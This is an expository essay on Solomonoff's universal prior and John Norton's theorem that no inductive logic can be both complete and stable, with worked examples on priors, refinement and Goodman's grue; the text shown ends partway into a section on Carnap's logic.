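# Do universal priors give stable support to hypotheses?

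## Priors, support and the universal prior

Inductive support is how strongly evidence favours a hypothesis that it does not logically imply. A universal prior is one proposed way to measure it. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The prior is a single assignment of starting probabilities that covers every pattern a computer can produce and gives more weight to the patterns that short programs produce. Some writers think this prior settles how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, while others think the answer still depends on choices people make before seeing any evidence.

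Suppose a device prints binary digits, and the first ten are all 0. One hypothesis is that it always prints 0. Another is that it prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. Both fit these digits, so deductive logic rules out neither, but most people would say that the ten 0s support the first hypothesis much more than the second. It is harder to say how much more, and what determines the amount.

### Bayes' rule and the choice of a prior

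The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, set out for the prediction of sequences. A reasoner first lists the hypotheses under consideration, which must exclude one another and between them cover every option. Each hypothesis H gets a prior probability P(H), the degree of belief in it before any data. Each also assigns a probability P(E|H) to the evidence E, and this is its likelihood. The posterior, the belief in H once E is in, follows:

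$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(E|H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

Suppose the list has two entries, "always zero" and "every digit is the toss of a fair coin", each with a prior of 1/2. Ten zeros have probability 1 under the first and 1/1024 under the second, so the posterior of "always zero" is 1024/1025, or about 99.9%. If the prior of "always zero" is one in a million instead, the same ten zeros raise its posterior to only about 0.1%.

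If we add the rival that prints ten 0s and then 1s, and give all three hypotheses a prior of 1/3, the two that fit perfectly each end with a posterior of 1024/2049, just under a half. Both give the first ten digits a likelihood of 1, and when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors.

An old suggestion for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the problem with this principle using 1000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. If we spread belief evenly over the number of black balls drawn, every proportion is about equally likely. But if we spread it over the 2^1000 possible sequences of draws, nearly all of it falls on proportions near one half, because about 10^300 sequences contain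 exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none.

For the device that prints digits, the two versions of indifference lead to very different predictions. Indifference over sequences makes the eleventh digit a coin toss whatever came before, since half of the sequences that begin with ten 0s continue with another 0. A reasoner with this prior therefore learns nothing about later digits from earlier ones. Indifference over the device's long-run proportion of 0s leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 11/12 that the next digit is 0 after ten 0s. This prediction seems more sensible, but the prior spreads belief over a continuum, so every exact proportion, including 100%, has probability zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so "always zero" gets no support however many 0s the device prints. Belief can't be spread evenly over an infinite list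 of separate hypotheses either, because the total would be zero if each had probability zero and infinite if each had the same positive probability.

### From random data to random programs

Solomonoff's proposal keeps the even spread but applies it to the code that generates the data. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang (2025) interprets this as assuming that the code is random, whereas indifference over sequences assumed that the data were random.

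A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on tapes. The monotone Turing machine used here reads its input tape in one direction and cannot erase what it writes on its output tape. A universal monotone machine U can imitate every other monotone machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe the construction in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. The input begins with a code word I(i), which picks out the i-th machine T_i from a list of all monotone machines. U then imitates T_i on the rest of the input, p, so U(I(i)p) = T_i(p). The universal machine used to measure programs is called the reference machine. It acts as a programming language, its input is a program, and the program's length ℓ(p) is its number of bits.

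To measure how simple a string x is, we can count the bits in the shortest program that makes the reference machine print it. This number is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, whereas the shortest program for the random digits has to list every digit. The measure is named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who reached it independently of Solomonoff. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, quote Kolmogorov's acknowledgement that Solomonoff had come to similar conclusions.

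The universal prior M counts every program for x and not only the shortest:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if removing any bits from its end stops it from producing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly with useless bits added to its end. Since 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the probability that tosses of a fair coin spell out p, M(x) is the probability that the reference machine, fed with random bits, prints something that begins with x. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution to the sum, which creates a preference for simple patterns without a separate rule. The probability that the next digit after x is 0 is M(x0)/M(x).

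In the toy example below, machines A and B each have four programs and produce the same four outputs. They differ only in which program produces which output.

| Output | Program on A | Weight on A | Program on B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0s for ever | 0 | 1/2 | 110 | 1/8 |
| 1s for ever | 10 | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| ten 0s, then 1s for ever | 110 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ten 0s, then nothing | 111 | 1/8 | 111 | 1/8 |

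On machine A, three programs print ten 0s, with weights 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, so M of that string is 3/4. "Always zero" accounts for 1/2 of that total, so its posterior is 2/3. On machine B, with the same evidence and the same set of hypotheses, the total is again 3/4, but "always zero" accounts for only 1/8, so its posterior is 1/6.

Neither toy is universal. A real reference machine has infinitely many programs, and some of them handle chance. For example, one machine on the list copies its input to its output, so it behaves as a fair coin when its input is random. If its code word has c bits, it contributes 2^(−c) × 2^(−n) to the weight of every string of n digits. M therefore includes the hypothesis that every digit is a coin toss, along with the deterministic hypotheses.

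Solomonoff's 1964 paper was more tentative than the later formalism. It proposed four models of induction and gave heuristic arguments that three of them were equivalent. One of the four assigned prior probabilities according to the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff acknowledged that the first part of the paper contains "few rigorous results". The second part applied the models to three problems. For a sequence of independent trials with a fixed unknown chance, they yielded Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the 11/12 in the earlier example. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff called his method essentially that of the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap, who had represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols and looked for a function that would assign every string a probability.

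### Semimeasures, mixtures and dominance

The last program in the table prints ten 0s and then falls silent. Because of it, the probabilities on machine A that a 0 or a 1 comes next are 2/3 and 1/6, which leaves 1/6 unspent. M has this defect on every reference machine. A probability distribution gives a string exactly as much as its two continuations together. A semimeasure ν only has to satisfy

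$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

where ε is the empty string. Wood and colleagues prove that for M the second inequality is strict at every string. Given any program whose output begins with x, there is a somewhat longer one that runs it, counts the digits and halts when it has printed as many as x contains. Those halting programs always hold some share of the weight.

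*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two ways to repair this. Normalization rescales the probabilities of the possible next digits at every step so that they sum to 1. The measure mixture drops every program that fails to print an infinite string, and it is also a proper probability distribution once divided by a constant. On machine A, both repairs raise the chance of an eleventh 0 from 2/3 to 4/5. They differ on the first digit, where normalization gives 0 a probability of 3/4 and the measure mixture, after division by its constant, gives 5/7.

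M is also not computable. No program can take an arbitrary string x and return M(x) to a stated accuracy, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print x. An algorithm can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to a total whenever its output begins with x, skipping extensions of programs already counted. The total never falls and it converges to M(x), but there is no general way to tell how close it is. A function with a computable rising approximation like this is called lower semicomputable. Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because the estimates of the numerator and denominator in M(x0)/M(x) both keep rising, so the ratio can move either way.

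The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin arrived at a universal prior by a different road. His construction, the universal mixture, starts from a list ν_1, ν_2, … of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which amounts to a list of every chance process that a program can approximate from below. It then takes a weighted sum:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_i w_i \le 1$$

The weights themselves must be lower semicomputable. M already has this form. Every program that prints anything consists of a code word I(i) and an input p, so grouping the terms of the sum for M(x) by code word gives a mixture in which the i-th machine, fed with random bits, has weight 2^(−ℓ(I(i))).

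Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, which matters more for the question of support. For any universal mixture, there is a reference machine whose M equals it on every string except the empty one. Choosing a reference machine in Solomonoff's construction therefore amounts to choosing weights over hypotheses in Levin's, and any weights that meet Levin's conditions correspond to some machine.

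Researchers use the name "Solomonoff prior" loosely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it can mean M, which assigns probabilities to data, or the weights 2^(−K(ν)), which assign probabilities to hypotheses, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for hypothesis ν. Lang stresses that different weights on hypotheses can yield the same M, either exactly or up to a constant factor.

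A semimeasure δ dominates a semimeasure μ if there is a constant c > 0 such that δ(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every string x. A universal mixture ξ dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν_j, because the sum ξ(x) is at least as large as its j-th term, w_j·ν_j(x). The M of one reference machine is itself one of the semimeasures in the mixture that defines the M of any other, so any two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor, the same for all strings. That factor depends on the pair of machines and can be large. Even when it is small, predictions can differ. The priors of toy machines A and B never differ by more than a factor of four on any string, but they favor opposite values for the eleventh digit.

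In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi sees the universal distribution as a partial solution to the old problem of finding a valid prior for Bayes' rule, because it can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

### Language, machine and division of possibilities

Solomonoff wanted a general method for extrapolating any sequence of symbols. In 1960 he thought it "somewhat plausible" that the method's predictions would be largely independent of which universal machine was used, provided the sequence held enough information. Designers of idealised agents, most prominently Marcus Hutter with AIXI, later adopted the prior as their agents' starting beliefs. Even its advocates have disagreed about its objectivity. Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior "completely objective", while Solomonoff listed subjectivity among its properties in abstracts of 2003 and 2009.

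The disagreement depends on three kinds of choice, which are easy to confuse. One is the choice of language, the terms used to describe the evidence and the hypotheses. Wei Dai, in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the method works on strings of symbols, but nobody's experience comes in that form. Suppose a lamp has been off for ten seconds. One observer writes 0 for "off" and 1 for "on", and records 0000000000. Another uses the same code in odd seconds and the opposite code in even ones, and records 0101010101. So "always off" is a constant string for the first observer and an alternating one for the second.

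The choice of reference machine comes next. It determines how long a program must be to print the string, as with machines A and B, but doesn't change the string itself. Dai calls the machine a "free parameter" in what was supposed to be a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation.

The remaining choice is how finely to divide the possibilities. The atoms of a set of propositions are the most specific possibilities it can express. One can always replace an atom with several more specific possibilities that are together equivalent to it, which is called a disjunctive refinement. Rathmanner and Hutter give an example with ravens. An observer who records only "black" or "not black", and is indifferent over the proportions, starts by expecting half of all ravens to be black. If the observer instead divides "not black" into "white" and "coloured", and is indifferent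 over the three proportions, the expected share of black ravens falls to a third before any ravens are observed. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 11/12 with two categories and 11/13 with three.

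## Norton's proof that no inductive logic is both complete and stable

Splitting "not black" into "white" and "coloured" lowered the probability that the next raven is black, although neither the observations nor the hypothesis had changed. The same problem arises in other examples, and even in inductive logics that don't use probability. In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2019) sets three conditions that a general logic of inductive support ought to meet and proves that only a trivial logic can meet all of them.

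The theorem concerns [A|B], the strength of inductive support that proposition B gives to proposition A. This strength can be a conditional probability but doesn't have to be. Norton assumes only that some strengths exceed others, that another strength lies between any two unequal ones, and that there is a maximum and a minimum. Support is at its maximum when A and B entail each other, and at its minimum when B contradicts A. The propositions come from a fixed, finite list, which may be long enough to include every hypothesis and piece of evidence in science. Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" generates a larger set, a Boolean algebra, in which every proposition except the contradiction is an atom or a disjunction of atoms. With three atoms, for example, there are eight propositions: the contradiction, the three atoms, the three disjunctions of two atoms, and the disjunction of all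 three, which is always true.

### Completeness and external content

A complete inductive logic would contain every fact about support within its domain. We could then calculate how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis in that domain, much as we can calculate answers to questions about prime numbers. Such a logic can't borrow judgements of support from outside, and the book chapter *No Place to Stand* (Norton, 2021) shows how easily we can borrow one without noticing.

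Suppose there are ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones. If each group gets a prior of 1/2, spread evenly over its members, each simple hypothesis starts with 1/20 and each complicated one with 1/200. When a simple and a complicated hypothesis fit the data equally well, the simple one ends up ten times as probable. The axioms of probability also permit an even spread over all 110 hypotheses, which would remove this advantage. The preference for simplicity therefore comes from the decision to give the two groups equal weight, and the calculation does not show that evidence favours simplicity. Norton calls a preference added in this way external inductive content, and he puts Solomonoff's preference for short programs in the same category.

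One might enlarge the domain to include whatever evidence justifies that decision, and enlarge it again if the new evidence also depends on something outside the domain. Completeness means that this process can end. Norton argues that once it ends, the only resources left inside the domain are logical ones, the facts about which propositions entail which. He therefore requires that these facts alone determine every strength of support. A logic that meets this requirement is called deductively definable.

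The requirement allows the simplest form of hypothetico-deductive confirmation, in which evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it. It also allows a graded version, in which a hypothesis made up of m atoms gets support m/n from evidence that it entails and that is made up of n atoms. The axioms of probability also use only logical relations. They leave many assignments open, but adding the purely logical condition that all atoms are equally probable leaves only one. But a rule that gives four atoms the probabilities 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10 is not deductively definable, because no entailment distinguishes the atom with 1/10 from the atom with 4/10.

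### Counting atoms

If we swap the names of two atoms throughout an algebra, the pattern of entailments stays the same. For instance, the atom a₁ entails "a₁ or a₂", and after the swap a₂ entails "a₂ or a₁". A deductively definable logic must therefore assign equal support to any two pairs of propositions when relabelling atoms turns one pair into the other.

Two propositions A and B divide the atoms into four regions: those in both, those in A only, those in B only, and those in neither. Suppose another pair, C and D, divides the atoms into regions of the same four sizes. We can then match the atoms region by region, and this matching is a relabelling that turns A into C and B into D. So [A|B] must equal [C|D]. Nothing about A and B can affect the strength except the sizes of the regions, which is the content of Norton's symmetry theorem:

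$$[A|B] = f\big(\#(A\,\&\,B),\ \#(A\,\&\,\neg B),\ \#(\neg A\,\&\,B),\ \#(\neg A\,\&\,\neg B)\big)$$

Here # stands for the number of atoms in a proposition. When the rule for [A|B] also refers to other propositions on the list, making m in all, the function f takes 2^m counts instead of four. Each choice of f gives a different inductive logic.

*The Ideal of the Completeness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2015) illustrates two of these logics with the hunt for an art thief. The police know that the thief is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh, and these four possibilities are the atoms. They then learn that the thief is in an Atlantic port, which rules out Pittsburgh. Classical probability measures the support that evidence B gives hypothesis A by dividing the number of atoms in "A and B" by the number in B, so Boston gets a support of 1/3. "Boston or Pittsburgh"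 also gets 1/3, because the formula ignores any part of a hypothesis that the evidence excludes.

Norton finds this odd, since the evidence points to Boston and away from Pittsburgh. His alternative, "specific conditioning", penalises a hypothesis for extending beyond the evidence:

$$[A|B]_{SC} = \frac{\#(A\,\&\,B)^2}{\#A \cdot \#B}$$

For Boston this gives 1/(1 × 3), again 1/3. For "Boston or Pittsburgh" it gives 1/(2 × 3), or 1/6. Specific conditioning doesn't satisfy the probability calculus, but the theorem still applies to it because its strengths depend only on atom counts.

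### Refinement and stability

With only four atoms, a deductively definable logic has to give Boston and New York the same support. The police might object that New York has many more places to hide. To account for this, they have to make a disjunctive refinement, which splits the atom "New York" into several, one for each hiding place, and does the same for the other cities.

Some refinements improve accuracy. Norton considers a dart that lands at random on a square board, and asks for the probability that it hits the largest circle that fits inside the square. With ten equally probable atoms, eight inside the circle, the answer is 0.8. With a hundred atoms, 79 inside, it is 0.79. Further refinement brings the answer as close as one likes to the true value, π/4, or about 0.785. Other refinements ought to make no difference. For example, which side of the table a die lands on has no bearing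 on the number it shows.

The condition of asymptotic stability generalises from such cases. It requires every strength of support to have a limiting value. For any interval around that value, however narrow, there must be some refinement after which the strength stays inside the interval under all further refinements. Early refinements may change the support a great deal, but eventually further ones make a negligible difference.

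Norton requires stability because the same propositions can belong to many algebras, some finer than others, and in general each algebra yields a different strength of support. Without stability, there would be no single answer to how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. He thinks demanding the same answer in every algebra would be too strict, so he asks only that the answers settle once the algebra is fine enough.

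Support values in deductively definable logics don't settle, because anyone can change atom counts at will. If two atoms each have classical support of 1/2, splitting one into 99 parts raises its support to 99/100 and lowers the other's to 1/100. Splitting the other atom instead reverses the figures. Norton calls such refinements malicious, and describes his example as an amplified version of a problem that John Maynard Keynes raised in 1921 for the principle of indifference. In Norton's retelling, an Australasian either is or isn't a New Zealander, and indifference gives each possibility 1/2. But a New Zealander is from either the North Island or the South Island. Indifference over the resulting three possibilities gives each 1/3, which raises the probability of "New Zealander" to 2/3.

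Norton imagines that the thief being hunted has an accomplice at police headquarters who decides how finely to divide each city. The table below shows how much support the evidence "Atlantic port" gives under different divisions.

| Hiding places in Boston / New York / Philadelphia / Pittsburgh | Boston, classical | New York, classical | Boston or Pittsburgh, specific conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
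| 10 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.971 |
| 10 / 1,000 / 10 / 10 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.005 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 / 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.003 |

When the accomplice lists 1,000 hiding places in Boston and ten in each of the other cities, classical support for Boston rises from 1/3 to 1000/1020. If the accomplice lists 1,000 in New York instead, support for Boston falls. Under specific conditioning, dividing Pittsburgh also changes the support, even though the evidence has already excluded that city. Further lists can always change the result again. After the accomplice has listed 1,000 places in Boston, a list of 100,000 in New York would reduce support for Boston to about 0.01.

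### Why all the limits coincide

These examples show that two particular logics are unstable, but the theorem covers every possible f. Its proof starts from the fact that refinement can add atoms to a region that already has some, but not to an empty one. Refinement therefore never changes which regions are empty, and the empty regions determine the logical relations among the propositions. For example, if the region "A and not B" is empty, A entails B.

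The support that the evidence "Atlantic port" gives to Boston has the same pattern of empty regions as the support it gives to New York. For any sufficiently fine division that settles the counts for Boston, another division gives New York the same counts. By the symmetry theorem, the two strengths are then equal. Each further refinement for Boston can be matched by one for New York, so the strengths stay equal at every step. If both strengths have limits that don't depend on how the division is refined, as stability requires, those limits must be equal too. The same argument applies to any two strengths with the same pattern of empty regions, so there is at most one limiting strength for each pattern of logical relations.

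The remaining condition, continuity, connects the patterns. It requires that the effect on the strength of changing a single count from one fixed number to another shrinks to zero as the other non-zero counts grow without bound. Classical probability meets this condition. If a million atoms of B lie in A, the probability of A given B is almost the same whether B has five other atoms or none.

Suppose two patterns differ in only one region, which is empty in the first pattern and occupied in the second. We fix the count in that region at a value large enough to keep the strength near the second pattern's limit as the other counts grow. By continuity, the strength also approaches the value it would have if the region were empty, which itself approaches the first pattern's limit. The two limits must therefore be the same. Since we can get from any pattern to any other by emptying or filling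 one region at a time, all the limits are the same.

If we empty the regions "A only" and "B only", A and B become equivalent and support is at its maximum. If we empty the region they share, A and B contradict each other and support is at its minimum. A logic that meets all three conditions would have to assign the same support in both cases, so it could not distinguish evidence that refutes a hypothesis from evidence that establishes it.

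Norton's *Deductively Definable Logics of Induction* (2010) presented a simpler version of the result without the continuity condition. It concluded that in the limit all hypotheses that are neither certain nor impossible have equal support, and that evidence equally confirms all such hypotheses that entail it. In the 2019 paper, Norton acknowledged that leaving out the condition was an error.

The continuity condition excludes, for example, the rule that sets support to 1 if the evidence entails the hypothesis, 0 if it contradicts it, and 1/2 otherwise. This rule is deductively definable because it uses only entailments, and asymptotically stable because refinement never changes the values it assigns, yet it has three different values. It isn't continuous, because a single atom of the evidence outside the hypothesis breaks the entailment and lowers support from 1 to 1/2.

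Norton shows that without continuity there is still only one limit for each pattern of logical relations, and he regards this as trivial too. That seems right for the three-valued rule, which doesn't help with induction because after ten 0s it gives 1/2 to both "always zero" and "ten 0s, then 1s". It seems less obvious for a rule that counts entailments. Suppose the list contains ten observation reports, and the support they jointly give to a hypothesis is the share of them that it entails. A hypothesis that entails eight reports gets 0.8 and one that entails three gets 0.3, and splitting atoms doesn't change either figure. But the figures do depend on how we divide the evidence into reports, since combining several reports into one changes the shares.

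### The comparison with Gödel

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic number theory leaves some arithmetical truth unproved, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. In *No Place to Stand* Norton compares his own result to Gödel's, with some hesitation. He calls Gödel's methods extraordinarily ingenious, his own "simple and mechanical", and his result "rather banal". He believes philosophers would have known it long ago if anyone had looked for it. But he considers it comparably significant for inductive logic, because it means that inductive inference can't simply be whatever follows the rules of some favoured calculus.

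The comparison is imperfect because Gödel's method produces a particular true sentence that the axioms don't prove, while Norton's theorem doesn't identify a particular fact about support that a calculus leaves out. It shows that entailments don't determine the strengths of support. To conclude from this that an inductive logic is incomplete, we also have to assume that there are definite strengths to capture. Someone who doubts that assumption could accept the proof and conclude that nothing is missing.

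### Richer logics

The proof applies to finite algebras built with "and", "or" and "not". Norton expects a similar result for any deductive logic that is symmetric enough and allows refinement. For infinite algebras, where an even spread over the atoms may be impossible, he predicts that the analysis will be harder but the result will still hold. The paper doesn't prove this prediction.

Relabelling has similar effects in a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number from 1 upwards. Norton (2020) discusses this lottery in *Author's Responses*, in reply to Matthew Parker. Norton argues that if the lottery is fair, renumbering the tickets can't change any chances. Some renumbering turns the even numbers into the multiples of four, so drawing an even number and drawing a multiple of four have the same chance, even though only half of the even numbers are multiples of four. Parker proposes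 a ranking in which a multiple of four is strictly less likely than an even number, but his ranking can't compare even numbers with odd ones. Norton points out that no consistent ranking can put the multiples of four below the even numbers, rank the even and odd numbers equally, and stay the same under every renumbering.

The no-go theorem isn't at issue in that exchange, or in Norton's replies in the same collection to Alan Baker, Paul Bartha, Kevin Davey and John Earman. Earman complains that Norton undervalues the Bayesian account of induction. Norton calls this a fair rebuke, but says his target is the claim that the Bayesian account applies everywhere.

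Predicate logic, which can express facts about individuals and their properties, offers a better chance of avoiding Norton's result than he allows. Take two ravens and the property "black". There are four atoms: both ravens are black, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Swapping the ravens, or swapping "black" with "not black", never turns "both" into "only the first". A logic that respects only these swaps can therefore give 1/3 each to "both" and "neither" and 1/6 each to the two mixed cases. If the first raven is black, the probability that the second is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so this logic allows learning from experience.

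Norton could reply that entailments alone don't distinguish "both" from "only the first", and that the difference comes from the subject-predicate form of the sentences. In any case, refinement creates the same trouble as before. He notes that we can split predicates just as we split atoms. If we split "not black" into k colours and are indifferent over the proportions of all the colours, then after we see ten black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 11/(11 + k), which is 1/10 for k = 99.

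Another way to enrich the logic is to let support depend on more than two propositions. One could write [H|E,B] for the support that evidence E gives to hypothesis H against background B, or define a four-place measure that compares two hypotheses. Norton replies that the argument hardly uses the restriction to two places. If the richer measure is a function of two-place strengths, the theorem carries over automatically. Otherwise, deductive definability still makes the measure depend only on the atom counts of its three or four propositions, and malicious refinements can still manipulate those counts.

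### Preferred refinements and weaker stability

Forbidding refinement would avoid the instability. For a die, one could stipulate that the six faces are atoms that cannot be split, or that the proper language for dice mentions nothing else. Norton agrees that this restores a useful logic, but the logic is then incomplete. In a deductively definable logic, fixing the six faces as the atoms amounts to assuming that each has equal support, and this judgement about dice does not follow from any entailment.

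We might try to justify the choice of atoms with a further inductive argument, based on how dice are made or on past throws. If this argument uses the same calculus, we can merge it with the original calculation, but the theorem then applies to the merged calculation. If we keep the two apart, we need a rule from outside both calculations to carry results from one to the other. Norton's example of such a rule is a version of David Lewis's principal principle, which sets the support for an outcome equal to its physical chance.

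A less drastic response is to weaken the demand for stability. Norton's condition covers every refinement, including lopsided ones that split one atom into a thousand parts and leave the rest alone. The dartboard calculation converged only because each refinement divided the whole board into parts of equal area. We could therefore require stability only under uniform refinements, which split every atom into the same number of parts. Classical probability and specific conditioning both pass this test. For example, dividing each of the four cities into ten hiding places, or ten million, leaves the strengths of support unchanged.

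But the answers still depend on where refinement starts. If we begin with "New Zealander" and "not a New Zealander", uniform refinement keeps the classical probability of "New Zealander" at 1/2 forever. If we begin with the two islands listed separately, it stays at 2/3. Both sequences are stable, but they never agree. Someone who is content with degrees of support relative to a starting partition can accept this and keep a logic that is deductively definable and far from trivial. *No Place to Stand* holds that a logic whose strengths never settle has no value, because it can't represent a definite strength of support. This is a reasonable standard for anyone who believes that such strengths exist apart from any partition, but the theorem presupposes the standard and provides no independent argument for it.

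### Principles that are a priori but not deductive

The step from completeness to deductive definability can also be questioned. Norton treats a judgement of support as external unless entailments determine it. But a principle might be a priori (knowable without evidence) and still not follow from entailments among the propositions in question. Some philosophers would say this about a preference for simpler hypotheses. A deductive argument from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" uses a rule that is not one of its premises, and nobody calls the argument incomplete for leaving it out. An inductive argument might likewise use a rule that is not among its premises and still be complete.

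Such a rule could treat atoms unequally, so the symmetry theorem would not apply to it. The no-go theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single correct inductive logic whose principles go beyond entailment. This logic would be incomplete by Norton's definition, but only in the sense that its principles aren't deductive, which anyone defending them already accepts.

Norton has a separate argument against them. In *No Place to Stand* he says that simpler hypotheses deserve a higher prior in some circumstances and not in others, so the preference for simplicity rests on contingent facts about the world, which need evidence of their own. This is a substantive claim about simplicity, and the counting of atoms doesn't support it. But the theorem does mean that anyone who proposes an a priori principle has to explain why some atoms should be favored over others, and can't do so from logical relations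 alone.

### Freely chosen priors

Subjective Bayesians avoid the symmetry theorem differently, by treating probabilities as degrees of belief and letting each person choose any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Two atoms can then have different probabilities just because someone thinks they should. Norton accepts that this blocks the proof, but objects that the resulting conditional probabilities no longer measure inductive support. They mix the strength of the evidence with the opinions in the prior, and he doubts that further evidence separates the two.

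A simple measure of confirmation is the difference between the posterior and the prior, but it doesn't isolate the evidence's contribution because it depends heavily on the prior. For "always zero" after ten 0s, with a fair coin as the only rival, the difference is 0.499 if the prior was 1/2 but only about 0.001 if it was one in a million.

The likelihood ratio does better, because in the same example it is 1024 whatever the priors. Norton considers it the best candidate for a measure free of opinion, but he points to unpublished work by Greg Gandenberger, according to which it runs into difficulties much like those of the principle of indifference. The ratio also requires both hypotheses to assign a definite probability to the data. The two in the example do, but "the digits don't come from a fair coin" assigns none until someone decides how to weight the many ways it could be true.

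### What preferred partitions make provable

Once we give up completeness, we can prove quite a lot, even about logics that aren't probabilistic. Norton assumes in the 2010 paper that some partitions of the possibilities are "inductively adapted", which means that relabelling their atoms leaves all strengths of support unchanged. For a fair die, the partition into six faces is adapted, and so is the partition into odd and even. The partition into "one", "two" and "three or more" isn't, since the last atom is likelier than the others. He also assumes that there are adapted partitions of any size, and requires deductive definability and stability only within them. Malicious refinements produce partitions that aren't adapted, so the no-go theorem no longer applies.

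His first result is that inductive independence is generic. A proposition A is inductively independent of B if B and not-B give A the same support. If the logic is continuous, nearly all pairs of propositions in a large adapted partition come close to this. Most propositions in such a partition contain about half of the atoms. With 10,000 atoms, about 95% of propositions contain between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. Two typical propositions A and B share about a quarter of the atoms, so A overlaps about equally with B and with not-B. Classical probability then gives A a support of about 1/2 from either one, and specific conditioning gives about 1/4.

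So learning whether B is true leaves the support for most other propositions nearly unchanged. Norton cautions that the propositions that interest us may be among the few exceptions. For instance, a hypothesis and a prediction it entails are never a typical pair.

The other result is a limit theorem about a hypothesis H that entails an endless series of predictions E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. If H starts with more than minimal support and the predictions keep coming true, the support for the next prediction approaches certainty. The probabilistic version was already known, and it holds because the probability of H can't exceed the probability that all its predictions come true. If H has a prior of 1/1000, at most nine of the predictions can have a probability of 1/2 or less given that the earlier ones came true, because ten would make the joint probability at most 1/1024. The philosopher Richard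 Jeffrey found the result so close to jumping to conclusions that he was tempted to deny universal hypotheses any positive prior.

Norton shows that the result needs neither Bayes' rule nor the addition of probabilities. Every atom of H is also an atom of the conjunction of the first n predictions. As n grows, the conjunction's share of all the atoms can fall, but never below H's share, so it must level off. After that, each new prediction excludes almost nothing that the earlier ones had left open. To get from atoms to support, he needs continuity and narrowness, his term for the condition that any part of a hypothesis lying outside the evidence makes no difference to its support. Classical probability meets this condition, but specific conditioning does not, since it supports "Boston" and "Boston or Pittsburgh" to different degrees.

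The theorem concerns the next prediction rather than H itself. The hypothesis that a device prints a billion 0s and then switches to 1s makes the same early predictions as the hypothesis that it always prints 0. The theorem also requires H to start with more than minimal support, which depends on the choice of partition. If the adapted partitions are the possible sequences of n digits, "always zero" is one of 2^n atoms, its share goes to zero as n grows, and the theorem doesn't apply. This is again indifference over sequences, under which a reasoner learns nothing from past digits.

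## Why support depends on the choice of language

Norton's theorem concerns how finely we divide the possibilities, but support also depends on which predicates we treat as basic. Refinement adds atoms, whereas a change of basic predicates can keep the same atoms and only redescribe them. Under some inductive logics, even this reverses which hypothesis the evidence supports. The two kinds of change overlap, because a new predicate can often express distinctions that the old ones couldn't.

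### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. An object is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but the first implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

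Whether a color word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start from. The definition of "grue" mentions one if we start from "green" and "blue". But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", and "blue" as "bleen if examined before t and grue otherwise". Each pair defines the other by the same formula, so the form of the definitions gives no reason to start from either pair. The lamp observer who reversed the code in even seconds was using a grue-like vocabulary.

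A complicated definition doesn't disqualify a predicate either. Michael Titelbaum (2010) points out in *Not Enough There There* that "at home" applied to three different places while he was in graduate school, yet it was still safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. For centuries, Aristotelian physicists thought that objects naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles beyond it, a rule with the same structure as "grue".

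### Carnap's logic in several vocabularies

The logic described earlier for two ravens is one of Rudolf Carnap's. It divides probability evenly among the possible totals (zero, one or two black ravens), then divides each total's share evenly among the ways of reaching it. The resulting probabilities depend on which predicate we use for counting.

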